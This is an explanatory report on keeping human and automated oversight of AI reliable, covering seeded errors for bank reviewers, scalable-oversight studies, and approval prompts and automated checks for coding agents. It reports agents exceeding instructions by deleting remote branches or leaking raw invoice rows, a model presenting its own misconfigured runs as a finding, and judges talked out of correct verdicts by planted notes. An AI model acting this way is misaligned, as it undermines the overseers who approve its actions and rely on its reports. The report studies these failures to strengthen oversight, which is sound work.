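Seeded errors can keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many mistakes they catch. Airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images using a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. A screener who spots one of these threats learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the system's main purpose as training and monitoring. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, they tested whether inserted targets also help people find real ones.

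In the first experiment, 102 students searched 250 images for a T among Ls, and 10% of the images contained one. Adding 50 images with known targets and immediate feedback made the students significantly better at finding the targets in the original 250, while false alarms stayed around 2% or lower. The researchers detected no difference between scattering the added images through the session and putting them in one block that also contained images without targets.

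In later experiments, people who searched for two kinds of target benefited most on the kind that the inserted images showed most often. A bank that plants only misread transactions therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting misjudged explanations. The inserts also seemed to help by making targets appear more common, and feedback alone didn't explain the benefit. In the experiment with scattered images, one image in six was an insert. But a bank that seeds one error per 100 closures raises the rate of wrong verdicts only from about 0.3% to 1.3%, so the benefit may be much smaller.

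Reviewers should get feedback mainly on seeded cases. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people whether they were right after every case made the rare-target effect larger, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was no target. When reviewers miss a seeded error, they should immediately see which record contradicted the verdict. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, and said the failure "snapped me out of it". In the laboratory, falsely telling people that they missed targets also makes them more willing to report one, but a bank that lied to its reviewers about their mistakes would lose their trust.

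### Workload, variety and a second reader

People in the same interviews said they checked AI output less when they were rushed. A cap on cases per hour would remove some of that pressure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for limiting AI output to what reviewers can handle, and gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people develop them. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications.

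Neither source tests a cap, and extra time may not help by itself. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, including forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. A cap is meant to leave time for a full check, so if that takes nine minutes, the cap should be about six cases an hour. A bank that can't afford the staff for this should openly leave its lowest-risk closures unreviewed instead of pretending that someone checked them.

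Regular work without the model keeps investigation skills in use, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. It also shows the bank how its reviewers decide without the model's verdict. But Bagashvili's bank staff took about twice as long without AI, so a few hours a week seems a reasonable compromise. There is no good evidence on how much practice reviewers need.

Rotating reviewers between types of work is cheaper. Reviewers who spend a week on Level 2 investigations will see many more suspicious accounts than they do in the closure queue. This may remind them what laundering looks like, much as a burst of frequent targets might. However, the laboratory bursts came minutes before the rare targets, and the effect of a week of investigations might wear off quickly. Rotation also takes training time, and reviewers who move too often won't learn any type of case well.

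A second reader is the most expensive option, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Having two people search together didn't reduce the rare-target effect in Wolfe's experiments, and pairs of students did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulator. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader did help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in a simulated screening task, inserting test images worked no better than having two people screen. If a bank pays for a second reader, that person shouldn't see the first decision or the model's draft. Most banks could afford a second reader only for a sample of closures or for the riskiest types.

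### A sample month for ten reviewers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Ten reviewers each have 100 hours a month for reviewing, and the model proposes 5,000 closures. At nine minutes each, the closures take 750 hours to review.

| Activity | Amount per month | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases with immediate feedback | 50 wrong closures and 50 correct ones that look odd | 15 for reviewers, 50 for staff outside the team who prepare them |
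| Work without the model | One three-hour session a week each, or 400 of the 5,000 alerts in total | 60 |
| Second review, without seeing the first decision | 250 closures, mostly of high-risk types | 75 |
| Rotation | Two reviewers a week swap with Level 2 investigators | 10 for handovers |
| Meeting about missed errors | One hour for the whole team | 10 |

The extra work adds 220 hours, or 29%, to ordinary review time. This leaves the team about 80 hours for busy weeks. A team with no slack will drop these activities as soon as the queue grows.

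At the end of the month, the manager compares the figures with those from the first three months. Review time is useful mainly alongside other measures, since people also get faster with practice.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Typical review time falls from nine minutes to six, and reviewers catch 33 or fewer of the 50 seeded errors | They are skipping checks | Shrink the queue that week and find out which records they have stopped opening |
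| Review time holds steady but the catch rate falls | The errors have become harder to spot, or skills are fading | Compare decisions made with and without the model, then retrain if both are worse |
| Reviewers catch more seeded errors, but second readers find as many wrong closures as before | They have learned to recognise the seeded errors | Plant new types of error |
| Reviewers reverse more than five of the 50 odd-looking correct closures | They are objecting too readily, perhaps to earn credit | Review what counts as a justified overturn |
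| Second readers disagree more often with decisions made without the model | Reviewers are losing investigation skills | Double the time they spend working without the model |

A team that normally catches 80% of seeded errors will score 33 or lower by chance about one month in 70, or somewhat more often if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses. A score that low is therefore a reasonable trigger for action, but this threshold is poor at detecting a slow decline. If the true catch rate slipped to 70%, the team would score 33 or lower in only about a third of months, so the manager should also check the total for the past three months.

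When reviewers miss seeded errors, the bank should usually start with their workload. Five seeded errors per reviewer are too few to judge anyone on a bad month. Individual standards are more practical for airport screeners, who see far more images in a month than reviewers see files. The bank should also repeat its original test whenever the vendor updates the model, because reviewers may have spent months learning to catch errors that the new version no longer makes.

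## Checking AI answers with the help of AI

Seeded errors and second readers work only if someone can work out the right verdict, given enough time. People who train and test AI systems can't always count on that, because models now answer questions that few people could answer. *Scalable oversight* means methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check unaided. Jain and colleagues call this "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest checking a large number of outputs, which is a different problem.

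Most of these methods give the person help from another model, or from the same one, which might criticise an answer, argue against it or suggest what to look up. But someone who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the criticism either, and can over-rely on both. A bank's reviewers are in much the same position if it buys a second model to check the first one's drafts. Mistakes can also spread. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, so a model may learn to repeat any error that raters regularly miss.

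### An early success and a less flattering explanation

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used a design called sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then score those answers against ones they already trust.

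With a chatbot's help, one group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions and another answered 100 questions about short stories, with five minutes for each question and its 5,000-word story. In both groups, people with the chatbot scored about ten percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. However, each result came from only four people. The researchers excluded a fifth person in each group who scored higher unaided than the chatbot, because the study was designed for people who need help.

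In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, while those who ended up with the wrong one sent 5.6. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. We might expect the opposite if people had succeeded by cross-examining the chatbot. But the pattern doesn't show that questioning the chatbot did harm, since people also talk for longer about hard questions.

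Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. This can beat both the person and the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of those and 70% of the others. The person gets 30 right from memory and 49 by deferring, for a total of 79, compared with the model's 70. But they haven't spotted a single mistake in the 70 answers they accepted. Their advantage over the model is

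(share of questions the person knows) × (model's error rate on those questions).

Now suppose a newer model is right on 98% of the questions the person knows and 90% of the others. The person scores 93 and the model about 92, so the person's advantage is almost gone. The person's seven remaining errors are all in answers they had no way to judge.

This is a sensible way to use a chatbot, but as oversight it can catch only errors about things the overseer already knows. It also may not fully explain the original result, because conversation length had no detectable link with accuracy on the short stories. The strategy should keep working for longer in compliance, since an investigator may know things about a customer that no model has read.

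### Questions people couldn't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know. They gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They made a first guess, questioned the model and answered again. The instructions taught them techniques that had seemed useful in the earlier experiment, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model changed its answer.

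Participants' first guesses were correct 55% of the time, and their final answers were correct 71% of the time (95% confidence interval, 68% to 74%). They would have scored 75% by accepting everything the model told them.

Conversations with the model made people more confident in its answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. On average, someone who started out undecided would have ended up about 82% sure of the model's answer when it was right and 69% sure when it was wrong.

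Participants correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. Judging from their overall score, they also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the 576 questions it had got right, which is why they scored lower than the model. If their first guesses were as accurate on those 192 questions as on the rest, the conversations lowered their accuracy on them from about 55% to 38%.

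The researchers read the conversations behind the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer this time. Another 12 were due to luck, slips or outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from information it gave them. Participants therefore overcame about one in five of the model's errors by questioning it. Looking for contradictions would be little help against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deceiving people.

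Half the participants had first read arguments for both answers, written by the model. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and were significantly more accurate when it was wrong. The arguments caused no detectable loss of accuracy when the model was right, though a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Overall, participants who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. A bank that cares more about wrong clearances than about average accuracy might still want this kind of help.

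### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people internet access and more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, in similar fields, over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

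Participants who had GPT-4's list of suggestions averaged 73%, and those without it averaged 74%. Neither group did better than someone would have done by accepting every answer without research. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, so a better list might have worked. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. This disadvantage disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer.

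Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

In the same way, an AML reviewer who spends 20 minutes confirming the dates and amounts in a draft may end up more confident in a wrong clearance than one who only glanced at the draft. Extra time is more likely to help if the reviewer spends it looking for a fact that would show the verdict is wrong.

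Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, and they weren't randomly assigned, but the result suggests that seeing an answer first may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones.

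Hiding the model's answer may not be enough, because people who can guess it may still be biased towards it. Recchia and colleagues worry about this for evaluators who must decide whether a powerful model is safe and who already expect it to be good at whatever they are testing. A reviewer working through an alert queue likewise knows that the model's hidden answer is almost certainly "close".

### A model that finds another model's mistakes

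*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them, so the researchers knew which errors to look for. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience of the programming language and about 50 minutes per task, then reviewed the code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did.

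OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people reviewing code with help from CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs, outperformed people without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT reported some bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and included fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. A compliance team that used a critic this way would probably waste less time on bad objections, but its reviewers probably wouldn't find many of the errors the critic missed.

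McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to re-examine the answer with its criticism. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% got similarly low ratings. CriticGPT probably exposed real mistakes, but the comparison exaggerates its benefit because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some people may have deferred to its criticism.

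People checking an AI judge miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. The formulas used earlier for reviewers give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts had some ability to recognise errors but needed strong evidence before objecting. They caught 51% of false positives and 40% of false negatives, which include wrong clearances.

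### Two models arguing

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question could still tell who was right. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

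Early results on debate were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. One reason, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), is that consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point that evidence out. In 2024, researchers using language models as judges found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

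Two newer studies tested people on factual claims about which many of them held mistaken beliefs.

| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| | Consultancy | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology claims | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and, in consultancy, the single adviser. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it, a measure Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance. People who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the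 right one, which they call relative AI reliance. People with mainstream views who stayed wrong also gained about twice as much confidence after consultancy as after debate.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as debater and consultant. Topics included supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", and about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate significantly improved people's answers, but consultancy didn't. However, the debate group started ten points lower, which left more room to improve, and finished only nine points ahead. With roughly 90 and 80 people in the two groups, that final gap could easily be due to chance.

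A more serious objection is that people could have done better by asking a model. Claude Sonnet 4, which is weaker than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before seeing any debate. Someone who believed it every time would have scored 27 percentage points higher than the people who judged debates. Debate may still be useful, because it is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model is trying to give the right answer. But the result does show that beating consultancy is a weak test. A consultant is wrong half the time by design, so anyone who always defers to it scores 50%, whereas the models that banks use are right about most closures.

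Recchia and colleagues recommend a harder comparison called open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. As of 2025, they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. A bank considering a critic or a debate tool should similarly check whether reviewers who use it do better than reviewers who see the ordinary draft, and better than they would by accepting every verdict.

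In the study by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 46% to 65% when they combined the votes of people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to confident votes. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy. If a bank asks three people to review a difficult alert, it should therefore collect their decisions separately before they meet.

Replacing the people with models is riskier. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, narrowly missing statistical significance. The researchers also gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief and others a false one, then had them deliberate in panels of three. Outnumbered copies gave up a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered models corrected wrong answers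 more often than they gave up right ones.

### Whether better models make deference safer

Recchia's studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Deferring to current models may therefore be less of a concern, or the errors that remain may be harder for people to find.

One argument for deference is that an accurate model left unchecked can let through fewer errors than a weaker model checked by people. In the first study, the model was wrong on 25% of the questions and people failed to correct 62% of those errors, so about 15 wrong answers in every 100 got through. If a newer model is wrong on 10% of the same questions, only 10 in every 100 get through without any checking. Asking people to second-guess it could add errors, since participants in that study changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

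But as models improve, organisations give them harder work, on which errors may still be common. Gemini 4 Argon would probably do far better than GPT-3.5 on a two-choice law question, yet it failed more than half of the AML investigations in the benchmark described earlier.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. GPT-3.5 often revealed its errors by contradicting itself, and a more consistent model would do so less. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Because those consultants were still wrong half the time, the judges became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research on four oversight games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

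Whether staff should defer to a more accurate model depends mostly on whether its errors are accidental. If they are, and the bank knows how often they occur, deferring is safer for routine cases. Average accuracy is much less reassuring if someone can choose where the errors fall. A launderer who discovers one kind of account that the model always clears will use that kind, however well the model handles the others. Similarly, a more capable model would be better at hiding a flaw in its own work if it tried to, which matters to anyone who approves the actions of AI agents.

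Reviewers need a check that doesn't depend on the model's honesty or its choice of evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggests measuring two things for such a check: how often it passes a false claim when done properly, and how often people do it wrongly. Suppose a draft describes a customer's payments as rent, and the reviewer compares the payee with the land registry. If the comparison misses 5% of false claims when done properly, and reviewers make mistakes in doing it 10% of the time, at most about 15% of false claims get through. A more persuasive model can't change what the registry contains, though it could still persuade a reviewer to skip the check.

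## Approving the actions of AI agents

A bank that discovers a wrong clearance can reopen the case, but it may not be able to undo the harm if an AI agent deletes records or sends a customer's file to the wrong company. Many agents therefore ask a person for permission before they act.

Most evidence on how people answer agents' requests for approval comes from software development, where agents write code and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which agents went beyond what the company's staff wanted. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate versions of a program) from a remote server. A permission prompt gives users a chance to stop such a command if they read the prompt before answering.

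### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second model, rather than the user, checks commands that could do harm and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main study behind the change.

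A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

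The study shows complacency towards the agent, which had been asking for permission to do ordinary things all session. It doesn't show how people treat a second adviser, because the testers saw no verdict from the check. The decline fits the research on vigilance, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

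The testers also had little reason to care, since they had no code or customers of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved would do real damage. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for an engineer working on a live payment system. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. Its article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't tell whether they failed to recognise danger or rarely objected to anything.

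Developers working on their own projects also report skipping checks before they approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reading the finished code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

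Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. Even so, the result does not support the idea that knowing about the risk is enough to make people careful.

### How much a person adds to the check

The check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so it seems sensible to keep human review as well. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands the testers had approved, and that the testers refused six the check had allowed.

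| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the tester could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The tester adds about half a percentage point to the 89.0% that the check achieved alone. In general,

combined catch rate = check's catch rate + (share the check misses × share of those misses the person catches).

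The testers refused 14.6% of the commands the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed (95% confidence interval, roughly 2% to 11%). If they had been equally likely to refuse both kinds, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses and raised the total caught to 90.5%. So the testers added little mainly because they rarely refused anything, and to a lesser extent because they tended to miss the same commands as the check.

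Overlap between the reviewer's misses and the check's misses matters more when the reviewer is careful. Suppose a reviewer refuses 80% of all dangerous commands. If the reviewer also refuses 80% of the 116 that the check missed, about 23 get past both. If the reviewer refuses only 30% of those 116, but enough of the others to keep the overall rate at 80%, about 81 get past both.

People and models can miss the same harmful commands without influencing each other, because some are harder to judge than others. A command to erase an entire disk looks alarming to anyone. A command that overwrites a shared table may look like routine maintenance to both a person and a model if neither knows that other teams use the table. A second check is much more useful if it draws on information the first one lacked, such as a list of who depends on the table.

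These figures may overstate how well a person would do in practice. Someone reviewing commands after the check would see only those it had allowed, and would know that it had allowed them. In the phishing trial, analysts became much less likely to spot a malicious email once an agent had marked it safe. On the other hand, a person who got three prompts a day instead of 100 might read them properly.

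The workload is a problem too. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check catches 89% of these. A person who catches 5.2% of those it misses would stop about one dangerous command for every 175,000 commands the agent proposes. At five seconds per command, reviewing them would take over 240 hours.

The check's benefit also depends on who has the final say. If a person could overrule the check and behaved as the testers did, only the 137 commands (13%) that both the testers and the check refused would be stopped. Real users would presumably hesitate more after seeing that the check had blocked a command, but a design that lets them dismiss the block with one click could still lose much of the benefit.

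A second automated stage can also undo correct decisions by the first. Anthropic's check has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders only the actions the first one flagged. The second stage can therefore reduce false alarms, but it can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. In the company's earlier tests, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed, measured on 52 real cases, from 6.6% to 17%.

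### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. A high approval rate alone can't show this when most requests are harmless, but the higher rejection rate for plans makes the explanation more plausible.

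Users approve a plan for the whole job once, while they are still thinking about what the job is for, whereas prompts to approve individual commands interrupt the work, sometimes hundreds of times. Plans are also easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the user the least information.

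*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

But plans may need more changes. A user might reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a missing feature they forgot to mention or a better idea they had while reading it. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average. A fair test would put the same dangerous step into plans for some users and into single prompts for others, then compare how many in each group caught it. Until someone runs that test, the 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch a harmful one.

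Repeated approval of commands is hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and that a tool shouldn't treat it as permission to act alone next time. The effect of a refusal isn't always clear either. One participant turned down several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

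Approving an agent's plan doesn't guarantee that its later actions will be acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. During the task, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The plan was fine, and the auditor is an approved recipient. The request is wrong only because the file contains the raw rows, which the agent added several steps earlier.

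One experiment tested whether a better prompt helps people notice requests that break the user's instructions. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each, and half the requests broke the instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
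| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Between the first prompt and the last, reviewers became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) and more willing to object (c fell from about 0.8 to 0.2). Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Stating the combined effect brought a further gain that could be due to chance, but it probably saved some time compared with the log.

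In an experiment where every second request was unsafe, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best prompt. They would probably do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rare and they haven't been asked to concentrate on approvals for 20 minutes.

### Whether a second model escapes the problem

A model doesn't get bored after 50 prompts, but it can still trust the wrong things.

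Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in pairs of program functions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They also gave the models notes in the style of a code-analysis tool, some of them false. Across eleven model set-ups, notes that falsely said a safety check existed lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. They improved it for some models, because the model searched for the check and found it.

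One of the models, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. But when the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of each kind. So it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check, like the students who could have checked a gauge.

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could have been chance. It worked better to have a separate model call check every claim first, then show the auditor which claims the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on functions the researchers hadn't used before. A second model improved by half as much, which again could have been chance.

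Models that can inspect the evidence themselves can also be misled. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four model judges tools to inspect an agent's finished work, such as the database it had edited. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had already screened the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the type of task, judges shown the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had previously got right.

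In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models among the judges examined the evidence, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it to agree with the note. Giving such a judge more time or better tools won't help much, because these failures mostly didn't come from lack of effort.

In Brown and colleagues' study, false notes that work had failed usually did more harm than false notes that it had succeeded. Liu and Gao found the reverse. This may be because Liu and Gao's alarms named a specific missing check, which the model could look up, while Brown and colleagues' notes gave only an overall verdict. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that its model reviewer leans towards caution.

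Telling one Claude judge not to defer to earlier reviews cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the share of its own mistakes that it fixed after reading a correct note also fell, from 30% to 12%. It's safer to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer until that reviewer has decided, as with a human second reader. Anthropic similarly gives its check the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval.

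Using a second model to check the first doesn't help when the two are too similar. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports that leading models favour their own output over text from other models or from people. A comment published with the paper suggests that a model judges an answer by, in effect, working out its own and comparing the two. A copy of the model that wrote the answer would therefore tend to make the same mistakes and approve them.

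In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ask whether models favour their own answers only because those answers are better. Quality and bias could each explain part of the preference, but a model that gives better answers on average could still approve its own wrong ones.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In an earlier round of tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their length limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra could easily find the report convincing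 and approve it, since it would probably interpret the empty answers in the same way.

A stronger model does not necessarily solve this either. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall, but their accuracy drops further on questions they get wrong themselves. Using a different company's model should reduce the overlap but not remove it, since all the models failed some of the same investigations on the AML benchmark.

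### Who should approve

Supporters of letting the automated check decide can point out that the alternative often isn't careful review. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off for some or all commands. When the company graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

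The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to use. Developers working on live systems may prefer to approve commands themselves, and they are also the ones who can do serious harm. Another weakness is that a model did the grading. Anthropic also cites an outside test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against its latest models without auto mode's check, so the check had almost nothing to stop.

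A stronger objection is that the check makes some mistakes that the user wouldn't, because the user knows what they meant by their instructions. Of the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the check missed about nine (17%; 95% confidence interval, 9% to 30%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, an instruction to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

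The case for human review depends on that knowledge. Some of the 52 cases are in the collection because an employee refused the action, so people sometimes stop an agent, perhaps including times when the check wouldn't have. We can't use these cases to compare catch rates, because the way they were selected favours people. But they show why the tester study may undervalue users. Its testers judged "clearly dangerous" commands in somebody else's project, where knowing what the owner wanted was little help.

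However, people don't take the time to do the review that would use this knowledge. With Hossain and colleagues' most informative display, 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 for the short prompt. If users approve commands without reviewing them, the company can still record that a person approved every one. Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies here, because the user takes the blame for a system that gave them no realistic chance to object.

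Some companies use both automatic review and human approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes automatic review and a policy on asking for confirmation as protections that users of two of the company's agent products normally get. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. This is consistent with its earlier article, which calls replacing careful human approval with the automatic check "arguably a regression".

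The objection to using both an automated check and a human reviewer is that they may be less independent than they look. In Hossain and colleagues' system, a program tracks where each file came from, and the reviewer's prompt relies on its record. The program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Blocking whatever it flagged, along with anything it lacked the evidence to judge, cut harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. But when the program misses a violation, the reviewer doesn't see the warning sentence either, and so is checking the program's work with the program's own evidence.

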